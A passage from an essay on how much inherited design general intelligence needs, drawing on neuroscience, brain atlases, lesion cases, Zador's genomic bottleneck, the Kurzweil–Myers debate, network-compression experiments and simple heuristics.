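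That history explains why human thought depends on the senses, but it doesn't show that all thought must. Yudkowsky conceded this when he wrote that the early attempts to build intelligence without senses were not inherently absurd. Those attempts had failed, but he noted that so had every attempt to build an intelligence that didn't walk on two legs. His case for the senses therefore rests on his hypothesis about what imagery does for concepts and thoughts.

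He was more worried about designers leaving things out. He called the search for one principle behind intelligence "physics envy" and thought it had misled AI research for most of fifty years. His example of a part that designers might wrongly leave out was face recognition, because it seems too specific to humans to matter to a machine. Some evidence from brain damage suggested that the same circuits help people acquire fine visual expertise of any kind, such as telling similar birds apart.

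Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to repeat human evolution, because designers can plan ahead and add several components at once. A project could begin with crude versions of all the necessary subsystems and improve them together. He warned that even this crude system would need a great deal of functional complexity. His claim is about the number and depth of interacting parts rather than description length, and one mechanism might still do the work of several levels.

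### Bennett's case for adaptation at every level

Michael Timothy Bennett gives a different reason to think that layers matter. A computer program can learn while the chip beneath it stays the same, whereas an animal's cells and organs adjust to circumstances along with the whole organism. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Bennett argues that living systems adapt more efficiently because their lower layers adapt too. He defines a system's intelligence by how little data and energy it needs to adapt, not by what it can do once it has adapted.

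Bennett's formal result, the Law of the Stack, is a counting argument. Each layer has a finite vocabulary of basic facts about its own state, and a *policy* is a set of those facts that the system holds fixed. A policy is *weak* if it leaves many options open. For example, "be in the kitchen by noon" is weaker than "walk to the kitchen through the hall at 11.58". Bennett measures weakness by counting the ways to add more facts to a policy without contradiction.

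Let W be the weakness of the policy in one layer. The options it leaves open become the vocabulary of the layer above, so that vocabulary has at most W items. A statement in the upper layer is a set of those items, and W items form at most 2ᵂ sets. No policy in the upper layer can leave open more options than there are statements, so

weakness of any policy in the upper layer ≤ 2ᵂ

A rigid lower layer limits the flexibility of everything above it. If the lower layer leaves three options open, the upper layer has at most eight possible statements, and with ten options open the limit rises to 1,024.

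The step from counting to intelligence depends on treating weakness as a measure of adaptability. Bennett supports this with earlier proofs that weaker policies are more likely to carry over to new cases, and with experiments in which a learner that chose weak policies outperformed one that chose short descriptions by 110 to 500 per cent. The formalism also assumes that each layer's vocabulary comes entirely from the options left open by the layer below, and that each layer's task is a more specific version of the one beneath it.

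Even with those assumptions, the theorem requires only that the lower layer leave enough options open, not that it change. Because the limit is exponential, very few options can be enough. A permanently fixed layer with 300 open options allows up to 2³⁰⁰ statements above it, or about 10⁹⁰. Bennett relies mainly on examples for the further claim that lower layers should adapt. A drone swarm without a leader survives the loss of any one drone, and soldiers with discretion can react faster than soldiers waiting for orders. He describes these as aids to intuition, not empirical proof. He also cites human brain cells in a dish that learned to play the video game Pong from fewer examples than an AI program of the time needed.

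Bennett limits his conclusion to today's AI systems, which run on fixed hardware. If that conclusion is right, it matters most for definitions of AGI like Chollet's, which are based on how efficiently a system acquires skills. A machine that needed a thousand times more data and energy than a person could still match human abilities, and it would be an AGI under a definition based on abilities.

### A brain that mostly learns from scratch

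Other researchers think that most of the brain is far less varied than its many functions suggest. They start from cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs a similar algorithm. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed a version of it in the 1970s. The evidence for it includes an experiment by Mriganka Sur's laboratory, which operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although they were arranged in a less orderly way.

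In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, says that a part of the brain *learns from scratch* if its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. By this definition, a neural network that starts with random weights learns from scratch, and so does a blank memory stick. Byrnes proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum all learn from scratch. He puts the cortex and striatum at about 80 per cent of the brain's volume and the cerebellum at about 10 per cent. He calls these three and some smaller regions the learning subsystem, and most of the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem.

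A region that learns from scratch can still have a complicated innate design. The genome may supply its learning and output rules, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each part learns at each age. Byrnes writes that the cortex would still count as learning from scratch if it contained 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places. He doubts that it does, based on the separate hypothesis of cortical uniformity. A critic of the parts premise needs both hypotheses, because learning from scratch alone does not limit how many kinds of learning algorithm the brain contains.

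One of his four kinds of evidence is the behaviour of newborns. If the cortex is useless at birth, the brainstem and hypothalamus must control everything useful that a newborn does, and some developmental scientists think they do. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. But experiments on infants are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, an infant has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, so what it can do may not be innate. Late control by the cortex also doesn't prove that the cortex learned it, because an innate circuit can mature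 late, as teeth do.

Byrnes also argues from the uniformity of the cortex, which in adults handles vision, speech, movement and planning. If all of it runs a similar algorithm, the differences between its parts must come largely from what each has learned, just as engineers can train one network design to produce text, images or music. Byrnes doesn't see the known differences between areas as a serious problem for this argument. Some parts of the cortex have three layers of cells and others have six or more, but the transitions between them are gradual, as one would expect if they ran variants of one learning algorithm rather than unrelated programs.

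His most specific evidence concerns tiny neurons called granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many different combinations before passing them on. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Their exact connections seem to be random at a small scale, and in fruit flies the corresponding cells connect differently even in genetically identical animals. A circuit that receives randomly mixed signals has to learn what they mean before it can use them. This argument is strong for circuits with granule cells, which many areas of the cortex have in their input layer but others do not.

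Byrnes has assumed the hypothesis for years while explaining facts about psychology and the brain, and he keeps finding explanations he considers elegant. This persuades him more than any other evidence, but other people have less reason to be persuaded, since someone using a flexible enough framework can have the same experience even if the framework is wrong.

He expects opposition from most evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker, and from Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as reasoning with probabilistic programs. He also disagrees with researchers who compare evolution to pretraining and think the cortex starts life with useful abilities that learning refines. Smell poses a separate difficulty, which he discusses in *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*. Animals can avoid a predator's scent without learning to, so his theory requires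 a route from the nose to the steering subsystem that doesn't rely on patterns learned in the cortex. He thinks a little-known group of cells provides one.

### What the steering subsystem does

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a company's tax software that lists which forms each state requires. Programmers call this "business logic", a collection of many specific rules that nobody could derive from a general principle. The brain's equivalents include instructions for vomiting, for getting goosebumps in the cold, and for becoming hungrier and less fertile when food is short. These circuits can change with experience, but usually in narrow ways. In the mouse hypothalamus, for example, one connection strengthens each time the animal wins a fight, and the mouse becomes more aggressive.

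The steering subsystem also guides learning by sending signals that reward or discourage whatever the learning subsystem has just done. Similar learning algorithms can therefore produce a squirrel that buries nuts and a person who seeks status. Byrnes thinks this arrangement is why the brain needs two visual systems. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird. The genome can't connect that response to the visual cortex, since no one can predict which cortical neurons will come to represent birds. A separate detector in the brainstem triggers the response instead. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited the duplication as an example of clumsy evolutionary design, but Byrnes says he would put two sensory systems in an AGI.

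Byrnes considers both subsystems necessary but attributes flexible intelligence mainly to a large learning subsystem. The telencephalon, which roughly corresponds to the cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 77 per cent in some parrots, 51 per cent in chickens, 45 per cent in crocodiles and 22 per cent in frogs. This order fits his view, but the proportion can't explain what is distinctive about human intelligence, because it is only slightly higher in humans than in chimpanzees. The human brain is also about three times larger overall than the chimpanzee brain.

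### Where the brain's variety of cells is

Two catalogues of the mouse brain published in December 2023 suggest that the greatest variety of neurons is outside the cortex. Until recently, many neuroscientists expected to find it in the cortex. Richard Masland, who had catalogued the cells of the retina, estimated that the cortex might have as many as 1,000 types.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, measured which genes were active in 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brain. A computer program grouped nuclei with similar activity and kept splitting the groups until the resulting groups would no longer differ by at least three marker genes. This produced 4,998 cell types, 97 per cent of them neurons. The researchers then located many of these types in thin slices of brain. The midbrain, the top of the brainstem,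 had the greatest variety of types, followed by the hypothalamus and then the two lower parts of the brainstem.

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who worked on that catalogue, proposed an explanation in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (February 2026). They adopt Byrnes's division and argue that the two subsystems grow in different ways. The learning subsystem grows by repetition. Areas of the cortex contain largely the same cell types in somewhat different proportions, and the striatum and cerebellum also repeat a small set of units. What an area does depends mostly on its inputs and what it has learned, so a larger cortex needs more cells but few new kinds. The steering subsystem grows by diversification, because each reflex or drive has its own inputs, outputs and timing. Swallowing alone requires a brainstem circuit to contract dozens of muscles in order while adjusting for breathing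 and the contents of the mouth and stomach.

They express the difference as a power law:

number of cell types = a × (number of neurons)ᵇ

The constant a sets the overall scale, and the exponent b determines how quickly variety increases with size. Chen and Macosko describe the exponents only as "sublinear" (b less than 1) for the learning subsystem and "superlinear" (b greater than 1) for the steering subsystem. If b were 0.2 in one region and 1.2 in another, for example, ten times as many neurons would come with about 1.6 times as many types in the first region and about 16 times as many in the second. Superlinear growth can't continue indefinitely, because a region can't have more types of neuron than neurons.

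If this is right, the parts premise is true of the brain but much less true of general intelligence. Chen and Macosko write that evolution expanded general intelligence mostly by copying a few modules and adjusting them. They point out that the human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee cortex in only six million years, which would have been easier if it mainly required extra rounds of cell division. The learning subsystem's design could then be fairly compact, even though an adult brain is extremely complex. The next section discusses how much design information the genome can hold.

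The number of cell types in a brain depends on how finely one divides them. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) compiled the other catalogue, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, from about four million mouse cells, which they sorted at four levels into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. The finest divisions are less reliable, as a program assigned cells to the correct group with a median accuracy of 98 per cent for subclasses but 87 per cent for clusters.

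Yao and colleagues also found that the upper part of the mouse brain has fewer types of neuron than the lower part, but that its types differ greatly from one another, while the lower part's are more closely related. This seems to conflict with Chen and Macosko's description of the steering subsystem's cells as "highly discrete". A measure that gave more weight to large differences would narrow the gap between the two subsystems, because a hundred slight variants take less information to describe than a hundred unrelated designs.

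Cell types are also an indirect measure of function. They reflect which genes are active, and many of the genes that best distinguish neurons control other genes during development. Part of the variety may therefore reflect where and when each neuron formed in the embryo, and *Can We Explain Thousands of Molecularly Identified Mouse Neuronal Types?* expresses cautious optimism that models of development can account for much of it. Neurons of several molecular types can respond alike while an animal eats, drinks or rests, and identical cells in different circuits can do entirely different things. Similarly, two microchips with the same transistors may have very different designs, which a count of transistor types wouldn't reveal.

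Humans and mice may also differ in the variety of their cortical neurons. *Human neocortical expansion involves glutamatergic neuron diversification* compares part of the human temporal lobe with two areas of mouse cortex. In the upper layers, the mouse neurons were six times as densely packed and fairly uniform in size, while the human neurons varied far more, with large and small ones side by side. The study concludes that the human cortex gained variety among its excitatory neurons as it expanded. It evidently did not grow only by adding more of the same neurons, although the extra variety is modest compared with the thousands of types elsewhere in the brain.

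### Reward functions as the complicated part

Adam Marblestone draws a lesson for AI from the same division in an essay for Asterisk. He separates machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and says engineers have substantially mastered the first two. He thinks they can still learn from the brain about training signals. Evolution, as he puts it, built a teacher as well as a learner, whereas AI developers usually train a system on one or a few simple objectives.

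The brain can't reward only survival and reproduction, because those results come too late for an animal to learn from them. Evolution supplied intermediate rewards for food and warmth, but also for play, exploration and company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each sends its signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came closer to the song it remembers from an older bird. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress this feedback.

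Fixed circuits also have to respond to ideas that did not exist when those circuits evolved. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed of a mistake in front of an admired scientist, when no innate circuit represents "scientist". Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. An assessor that first predicts a simple innate reaction can learn to respond to any learned idea that reliably precedes that reaction. Marblestone says that the theory is "far from validated in its details" and that testing it would take large brain-mapping projects.

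These accounts support one another less than they seem to, because they are not independent. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing, and Marblestone supports Byrnes by citing cell counts from the catalogue that Chen and Macosko helped produce. The second mouse catalogue is separate evidence that the lower brain has many cell types, but not that those cells encode rewards.

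Even if the reward functions are the complicated part, general intelligence might need very few of them. Byrnes thinks an AGI would probably need an innate curiosity drive, at least early in training, or it wouldn't explore enough to learn. It may also need something that directs its attention to people and language rather than, say, the shapes of clouds. He adds signals that help set up the learning subsystem, and says he doesn't really know what else belongs on the list. An AGI wouldn't need hunger, disgust or the fear of spiders. He argues that it wouldn't need the social instincts either, since some people who lack many of the usual ones are highly capable. His examples include sociopaths and a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala and feels few negative social emotions.

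Such cases show that people can do without particular drives, but not that a learner could do without nearly all of them at once, because each of these people kept most of the other drives and grew up among people with the full set. Byrnes's short list is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from removing one item at a time.

### What people can do without

Brain injuries and birth defects provide a more direct test of the need premise. If every subsystem is like the heart, as Yudkowsky suggested, losing any one of them should stop general intelligence. The brainstem comes closest to this. A small stroke there can stop a person's breathing or leave them in a permanent coma. But this shows what a person needs to stay alive and awake, and a machine doesn't need to breathe.

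The cerebellum, despite its many neurons, does not fit the description well. A few people are born without one, including a 24-year-old woman in China whom Feng Yu and colleagues described in 2015. She was one of nine such people known to have survived. She first walked unaided at seven, and her speech was unintelligible until she was six. As an adult she walked unsteadily, slurred her words and had a mild mental impairment, but she was married and had a daughter. Byrnes notes that people without a cerebellum can live independently and hold jobs, and concludes that an AGI could probably do without an equivalent. That seems right, although most earlier reports concerned infants and children with severe impairments and other brain abnormalities, and the adults who come to researchers' attention are the ones who coped best.

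In 2016, Matthew Glasser and colleagues made the most detailed map of the cortex, using brain scans of 210 healthy young adults to distinguish 180 areas in each hemisphere. Each boundary marks a change in structure, activity or connections, but it doesn't show that intelligence depends on having the areas on both sides. Byrnes thinks that some areas only speed up learning or serve purposes an AGI wouldn't have, such as smell, and he points out that infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

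Surgeons occasionally remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy in a child. Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues followed 71 such children in a 2004 study. Cognitive scores changed little for most of those tested before and after surgery, although many had been low beforehand. In 2019, Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had had the operation in childhood. All six had good language skills, and the networks in their remaining hemisphere were organised much like those of other people. In 2022, Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested 40 patients on recognising faces, which the right hemisphere tends to handle, and words, which the left tends to handle. The patients averaged above 80 per cent accuracy whichever hemisphere they had lost, though they did worse than people with both hemispheres. Patients typically also have a weak arm and leg on one side and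 lose half of their field of vision.

These cases are weaker evidence against the need premise than they may seem, though they are often cited as proof that the brain has parts to spare. The two hemispheres are near-duplicates, so someone who loses one has half as much cortex but still has a version of almost all of Glasser's 180 areas. The number of *kinds* of subsystem has hardly changed. The operations do support the idea of a general-purpose learner. If a child loses the left hemisphere early enough, the right one can usually take over language, whereas adults who lose the left rarely recover more than limited speech.

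Losing the same structure on both sides of the brain is a better test. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with epilepsy. Molaison could still reason and hold a conversation, and he scored above average on intelligence tests. But he forgot new events within minutes and needed care for the rest of his life, although he could still learn some physical skills through practice. He kept his general intelligence if it is defined by test scores, but lost a large part of it if it is defined as the ability to acquire new knowledge and skills.

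## How much of the brain's design the genome can carry

A brain grows from a fertilised egg, so whatever evolution contributed to its design must fit inside that egg, mostly as DNA. Neuroscientists disagree about how many subsystems a brain has, but the length of the human genome is known and can be used to estimate how complex the inherited design can be.

### Zador's calculation

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the size of the genome with the size of a complete list of the brain's connections. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each one carries at most two bits, and the whole genome holds at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

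Zador assumed that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand synapses each. A synapse connects one neuron to another, and recording which of the 10¹¹ neurons it leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

3.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 6 × 10⁹ ≈ 620,000

Zador calls this a gap of at least six orders of magnitude, which slightly overstates it. His figures leave out the strength of each synapse, which would add a few bits, but they also include the order in which a neuron's synapses are listed, which is unnecessary. Ignoring the order reduces the list to about 28 bits per synapse and the gap to a factor of about 470,000. Many neurons connect mainly to their neighbours, which would shorten the list again, but no correction of this kind comes close to eliminating the gap.

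The genome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has room to list every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A table with one bit for every possible connection would take 302², or about 91,000, bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the worm's genome can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits, enough for 2,000 such tables. The human genome is only about 30 times longer than the worm's, but the human brain has about 300 million times as many neurons.

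A mammal's genome therefore can't list the brain's connections and must instead contain rules for making them. Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. A short rule can wire a network of any size. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces an endless grid. Other rules match marker molecules on a growing nerve fibre with those on its possible targets. Zador also counts "find the network that plays Go as well as possible" as a simple rule, so a genome can get around the limit by specifying a way to learn.

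Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate, but his arithmetic is also compatible with Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch. The figure of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits is the length of one way of writing down the brain's wiring. The wiring's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of its shortest possible description, may be much smaller, as it is for the digits of pi. If part of the wiring has no short description, its details must come from experience or chance, because the genome is too small to specify them.

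If H means inherited design complexity, and the genome is the only large channel of inheritance, then H is at most 750 megabytes. An argument from human complexity therefore can't set a higher minimum for machines, however intricate an adult brain looks. Some other argument might still prove that machines need more.

### Kurzweil and Myers

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil started a public argument about this limit in August 2010 by suggesting that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain. He began with the same six billion bits, which he rounded to 800 million bytes. He said lossless compression would reduce them to about 50 million, assigned half of that to the brain, and converted the remaining 25 million bytes into code at 25 bytes a line. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he had estimated the useful content of the whole genome at only 23 million bytes, less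 than Microsoft Word.

The compression step is doubtful. Kurzweil's main example of redundancy was Alu, a sequence that occurs hundreds of thousands of times in the genome. But the copies have mutated separately, and lossless compression has to preserve every difference. Specialised DNA compression programs still need about 1.6 bits a letter, which leaves roughly 600 megabytes. To reach 50 megabytes, one has to discard differences on the assumption that they don't matter, which may be right but needs evidence from biology.

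The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, rejected Kurzweil's approach. He wrote that the genome contains molecular tools and conditional switches, and that the brain emerges as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he thought Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps regulate cell growth by activating one group of proteins and inhibiting another. Researchers had to discover this by experiment because they couldn't work it out from the sequence.

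That is a strong objection to deriving the brain's design from DNA. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to do so, and Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) noted that both men agreed it was impossible. Kurzweil had cited the genome to answer people who thought a system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. At 25 bytes a line, even one trillion lines would take up 25 terabytes, about 33,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome. Short instructions can be extremely hard to understand, so the obscurity of RHEB isn't evidence that the brain's instructions are long.

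Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, then made a better argument, that a process can gain information after it starts, so the amount of information at the start doesn't limit the complexity of the result. He wrote that nobody could count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and games require little information.

Myers is right about the adult brain, but this doesn't raise the limit on what evolution supplied, because experience comes from outside the genome, just as the games came from outside the processor.

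Myers also objected to Kurzweil's description of the cortex as one module repeated about a billion times. He pointed out that each pyramidal neuron, the main kind of excitatory cell in the cortex, is "as unique as a snowflake" in ways the genome doesn't specify. Some of those differences come from learning and others from chance. Even identical twins differ in the ones that come from chance, yet both have working brains. Someone building a brain might therefore need random variation, but wouldn't need to reproduce any particular pattern of it.

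### What else an embryo inherits

A genome needs a cell to read it, and a human embryo needs a womb to develop. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* describes genomic "encoding" as a metaphor, because even the statement that a gene codes for a protein assumes a normal environment with the right resources.

A condition can be essential to development and still carry almost no information. An embryo dies without warmth, but "keep at 37 degrees" is a short instruction. Some other contributions are easy to measure. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have their own DNA of 16,569 letters, or about 4 kilobytes. Cells also attach chemical marks to DNA that influence which genes are active. The human genome has about 28 million sites for the most common kind of mark, so one bit for each would add 3.5 megabytes, though the early embryo erases most of these marks.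 The physical structure of the egg is harder to measure, but it also contributes, because every cell comes from an existing cell and the genome never has to describe one from scratch.

A cloning experiment suggests that the egg and womb contribute little that distinguishes one kind of animal from another. In 2003 researchers in New Orleans replaced the nuclei of domestic cats' eggs with DNA from an African wildcat, and a domestic cat gave birth to a wildcat kitten. But the two animals are close relatives, so the result can't show how much information their eggs share.

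### Running a genome on a computer

The choice of reference computer creates a larger uncertainty, because the machine that runs DNA is a living cell. A gene doesn't have to describe how its protein folds, because the laws of physics take care of that. To run the same instructions on an ordinary computer, a programmer would have to add an interpreter, which in this case is a simulator of cells and their chemistry:

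shortest program that grows a brain ≤ genome + description of egg and womb + simulator

Nobody knows how long the simulator would have to be. The basic equations of quantum mechanics fill a few lines, so the simulator could be short if it had unlimited time to run. A simulator fast enough to use would need shortcuts, which can be long. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has about 93 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 370 megabytes, half as much as the genome, and the program covers only one part of the chemistry.

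The conversion can also favour the computer. A processor can multiply large numbers, which people find hard, in a single instruction, and a programmer can imitate a neuron's electrical pulses with four equations. An engineer building an AGI rather than an artificial embryo could skip most of the chemistry. Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines is therefore far too precise, and even 750 megabytes is only a rough scale for software. The interpreter could plausibly make that figure several times larger, but it would have to supply tens of terabytes to justify trillions of lines of code.

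### How much of the genome concerns the brain

Much of the genome probably does nothing useful. Biologists look for the functional parts by comparing species to find stretches that have changed less over evolutionary time than chance would predict, which suggests that selection removed harmful mutations there. Chris Rands and colleagues used this method in 2014 to estimate that 8.2 per cent of the human genome is functional. In 2023 the Zoonomia project compared 240 species of mammal and raised the estimate to at least 10.7 per cent. Those shares amount to about 60 and 80 megabytes, not far from Kurzweil's 50. The true figure may be higher, because some DNA keeps its function even when most of its letters change.

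Kurzweil guessed that half the genome is devoted to the brain. More than three-quarters of human protein-coding genes are active in the brain, but only about one in eight is markedly more active there than in other organs. Many of the others keep cells of every kind alive, which a computer doesn't need. If the DNA that controls genes divides in the same proportions, the brain's share of the functional genome is between 8 and 65 megabytes. The learning subsystem may need only a small part of this if, as Chen and Macosko argue, it grows mainly by repeating modules. No one has measured how much DNA each brain region requires.

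Evolution could apparently have made the human genome much longer, since the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long. Zador suggests that a small genome may be an advantage because it favours general wiring rules over detailed ones. Another possible explanation is mutation. A human child has around 70 new mutations. The larger the functional part of the genome, the more of these mutations do harm, and selection has to remove the harmful ones about as fast as they arise. Selection can therefore maintain only a limited amount of functional DNA, however much a cell could store.

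### Passing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a working neural network could pass through a genomic bottleneck. They used a large network, which performs a task and stands in for the brain, and a much smaller one that stands in for the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the marker molecules that guide nerve fibres. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair sets all the large network's weights.

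Training alternates between the two networks. The large one practises the task for a while, and the small one then learns to reproduce the resulting weights. Its imperfect copy becomes the large network's next starting point. The aim is to find a small network G that minimises

error of the large network before training + γ × size of G

where γ determines how heavily size counts. In practice, the researchers chose a size for G and minimised the error.

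Their network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters (adjustable numbers) and reached 98 per cent accuracy after ordinary training. A small network with 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression, generated weights for the larger network that gave 94 per cent accuracy before any further training, compared with 10 per cent for random weights. A generating network with 613 parameters gave a starting accuracy of 79 per cent. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered as well as their values. A network for sorting small colour photographs started at 76 per cent after 92-fold compression, compared with 89 per cent for the fully trained original. In the video game BeamRider, performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

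Another experiment used a simulated cheetah that earned points for running forward. Networks trained in the ordinary way often scored well by making it tumble or slide along on its back. With a network compressed 4.9-fold, the cheetah ran conventionally from its first attempt. When the researchers made gravity 50 per cent stronger, the cheetah ran badly at first, but the compressed network adapted faster than an uncompressed one.

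Transfer to new tasks was less consistent. Compressed weights from a small network trained on digits made learning to recognise pictures of clothing slightly slower than starting from random weights. Compression worked better between colour photographs and pictures of house numbers, where it reduced training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the weights gave the same reduction but meant passing on 92 times as many numbers. Early layers transferred well, but transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

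Alexei Koulakov, one of the researchers, says in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* that current technology can't match the brain's compression. He puts the cortex's capacity at 280 terabytes and the compression at 400,000-fold. But the ratio is a poor measure of progress because it depends on how oversized the original network was. Engineers can often delete 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. In this method, doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label, so a larger network could raise the ratio without doing anything more difficult. The compressed size is more informative. If 613 numbers can produce a network that reads most handwritten digits, the skill requires far less design than a count of 636,010 parameters would imply.

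Other researchers have found similar savings. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, got accurate networks with fewer parameters by training rules for which neurons should connect, instead of training each weight. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the method to a network that grows by repetition, as the cortex may have done. In one task, the network receives a stream of 0s and 1s and reports whether the last n digits contain an odd or even number of 1s. A module of 20 to 80 neurons first learns this for n = 2. The researchers then freeze its internal connections, add an identical module for n = 3, and so on, up to n = 40 in the tests of robustness.

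Earlier work by the same group found that the connections *between* modules can't simply repeat. Learning them directly means training 6,400 (80²) weights for each link between 80-neuron modules, and about 243,000 for the 38 links needed to reach n = 40. A small network can generate all of these weights from roughly 3,000 parameters, and that number hardly grows as the chain gets longer. The generated links were much more alike from one module to the next, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 after direct training. In modules of fewer than 60 neurons, they also withstood random disturbance better.

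A short rule suits this task unusually well, because each digit added to the sequence repeats the same operation. The savings were similar when the network had to compare the latest digit with earlier ones, which is a less uniform task. Both tasks are very narrow compared with the range of things a human brain has to learn.

The small networks are also unrealistic models of a genome. In Shuvaev and colleagues' method, what the large network learns feeds directly into the next "genome", whereas a child doesn't inherit the synapses its parents changed by studying. The experiments also leave out the chemistry of development. But they show that networks with specific, useful skills can have very short descriptions, and that training can find these descriptions.

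The most relevant result for general intelligence may be that compression didn't speed up learning in Shuvaev and colleagues' photograph task. They expected it to, but the compressed networks only started with a higher score and then improved at the same rate as random ones. Their method compresses skills that are ready at the start, which is closer to a spider's situation than a person's. Neither they nor Hamidi and colleagues tried to compress the learning rule, so we can't use their compression ratios to estimate how much of the genome a human capacity to learn requires.

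## Innate priors and heuristics, and what they save in learning

Besides finished skills, an animal can inherit a head start in learning, if it is born favouring the right hypotheses. In Bayesian terms, a prior is the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Evidence then changes the odds by a simple rule:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false)

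Suppose a young bird has to learn that red berries are poisonous. It falls ill after 80 per cent of poisonous berries and, for unrelated reasons, after 20 per cent of harmless ones. Each illness multiplies the odds of poison by four, and each berry without illness divides them by four. The bird stops eating the berries once the odds reach 64 to 1. If it starts at even odds, it must fall ill three more times than it stays well, which takes five berries on average. If it starts at 16 to 1 in favour of poison, the difference need only be one, which takes about 1.7 berries on average. If it starts at 16 to 1 against, the difference must be five, which takes about 8.3.

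No prior helps in every environment. A bird with an innate suspicion of red berries goes hungry where they are harmless. This is the sound part of the no-free-lunch theorems, and *Cognitive success* traces the idea back to David Hume. A prior probability of exactly zero is worse than one that is merely bad, because no amount of evidence can raise it above zero.

### Rules that ignore information

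A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger, and knows three cues about each: whether it is a capital, has a top-league football team and has a university. *Tallying* counts the cues in favour of each city and picks the one with more. *Take-the-best* checks the cues in order of how often each has been right, stops at the first one that differs between the cities, and picks the city that cue favours.

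Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that simple rules such as tallying and take-the-best can be both faster and more accurate than complex methods, although psychologists long assumed that such rules trade accuracy for speed. Their main evidence is 20 comparisons by Jean Czerlinski and colleagues between these rules and multiple regression, which calculates a weight for every cue. One task was to judge which of two Chicago schools has the higher dropout rate. On pairs used to fit the methods, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new pairs, take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time, tallying 69 per cent and regression 68 per cent. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while the other two methods used 7.7.

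The reason is overfitting. With few examples, some patterns in the data are accidental, and a flexible method learns them where a rigid rule can't. The rigid rule's advantage should therefore shrink as examples accumulate. On one of the 20 datasets, about house prices, take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases and lost to it with 100.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) tested a heuristic that predicts this week's share of doctor visits for flu will equal last week's. Between 2007 and 2015, the heuristic had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends, which at first combined 45 variables chosen from 50 million search queries. But the heuristic used last week's official figure, which Google's system ignored until its last update in 2014, so for most of the period the heuristic had less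 information, but of better quality. On the figures as first published, before corrections, a regression with two adjustable numbers did slightly better than the heuristic, with an error of 0.24 against 0.27.

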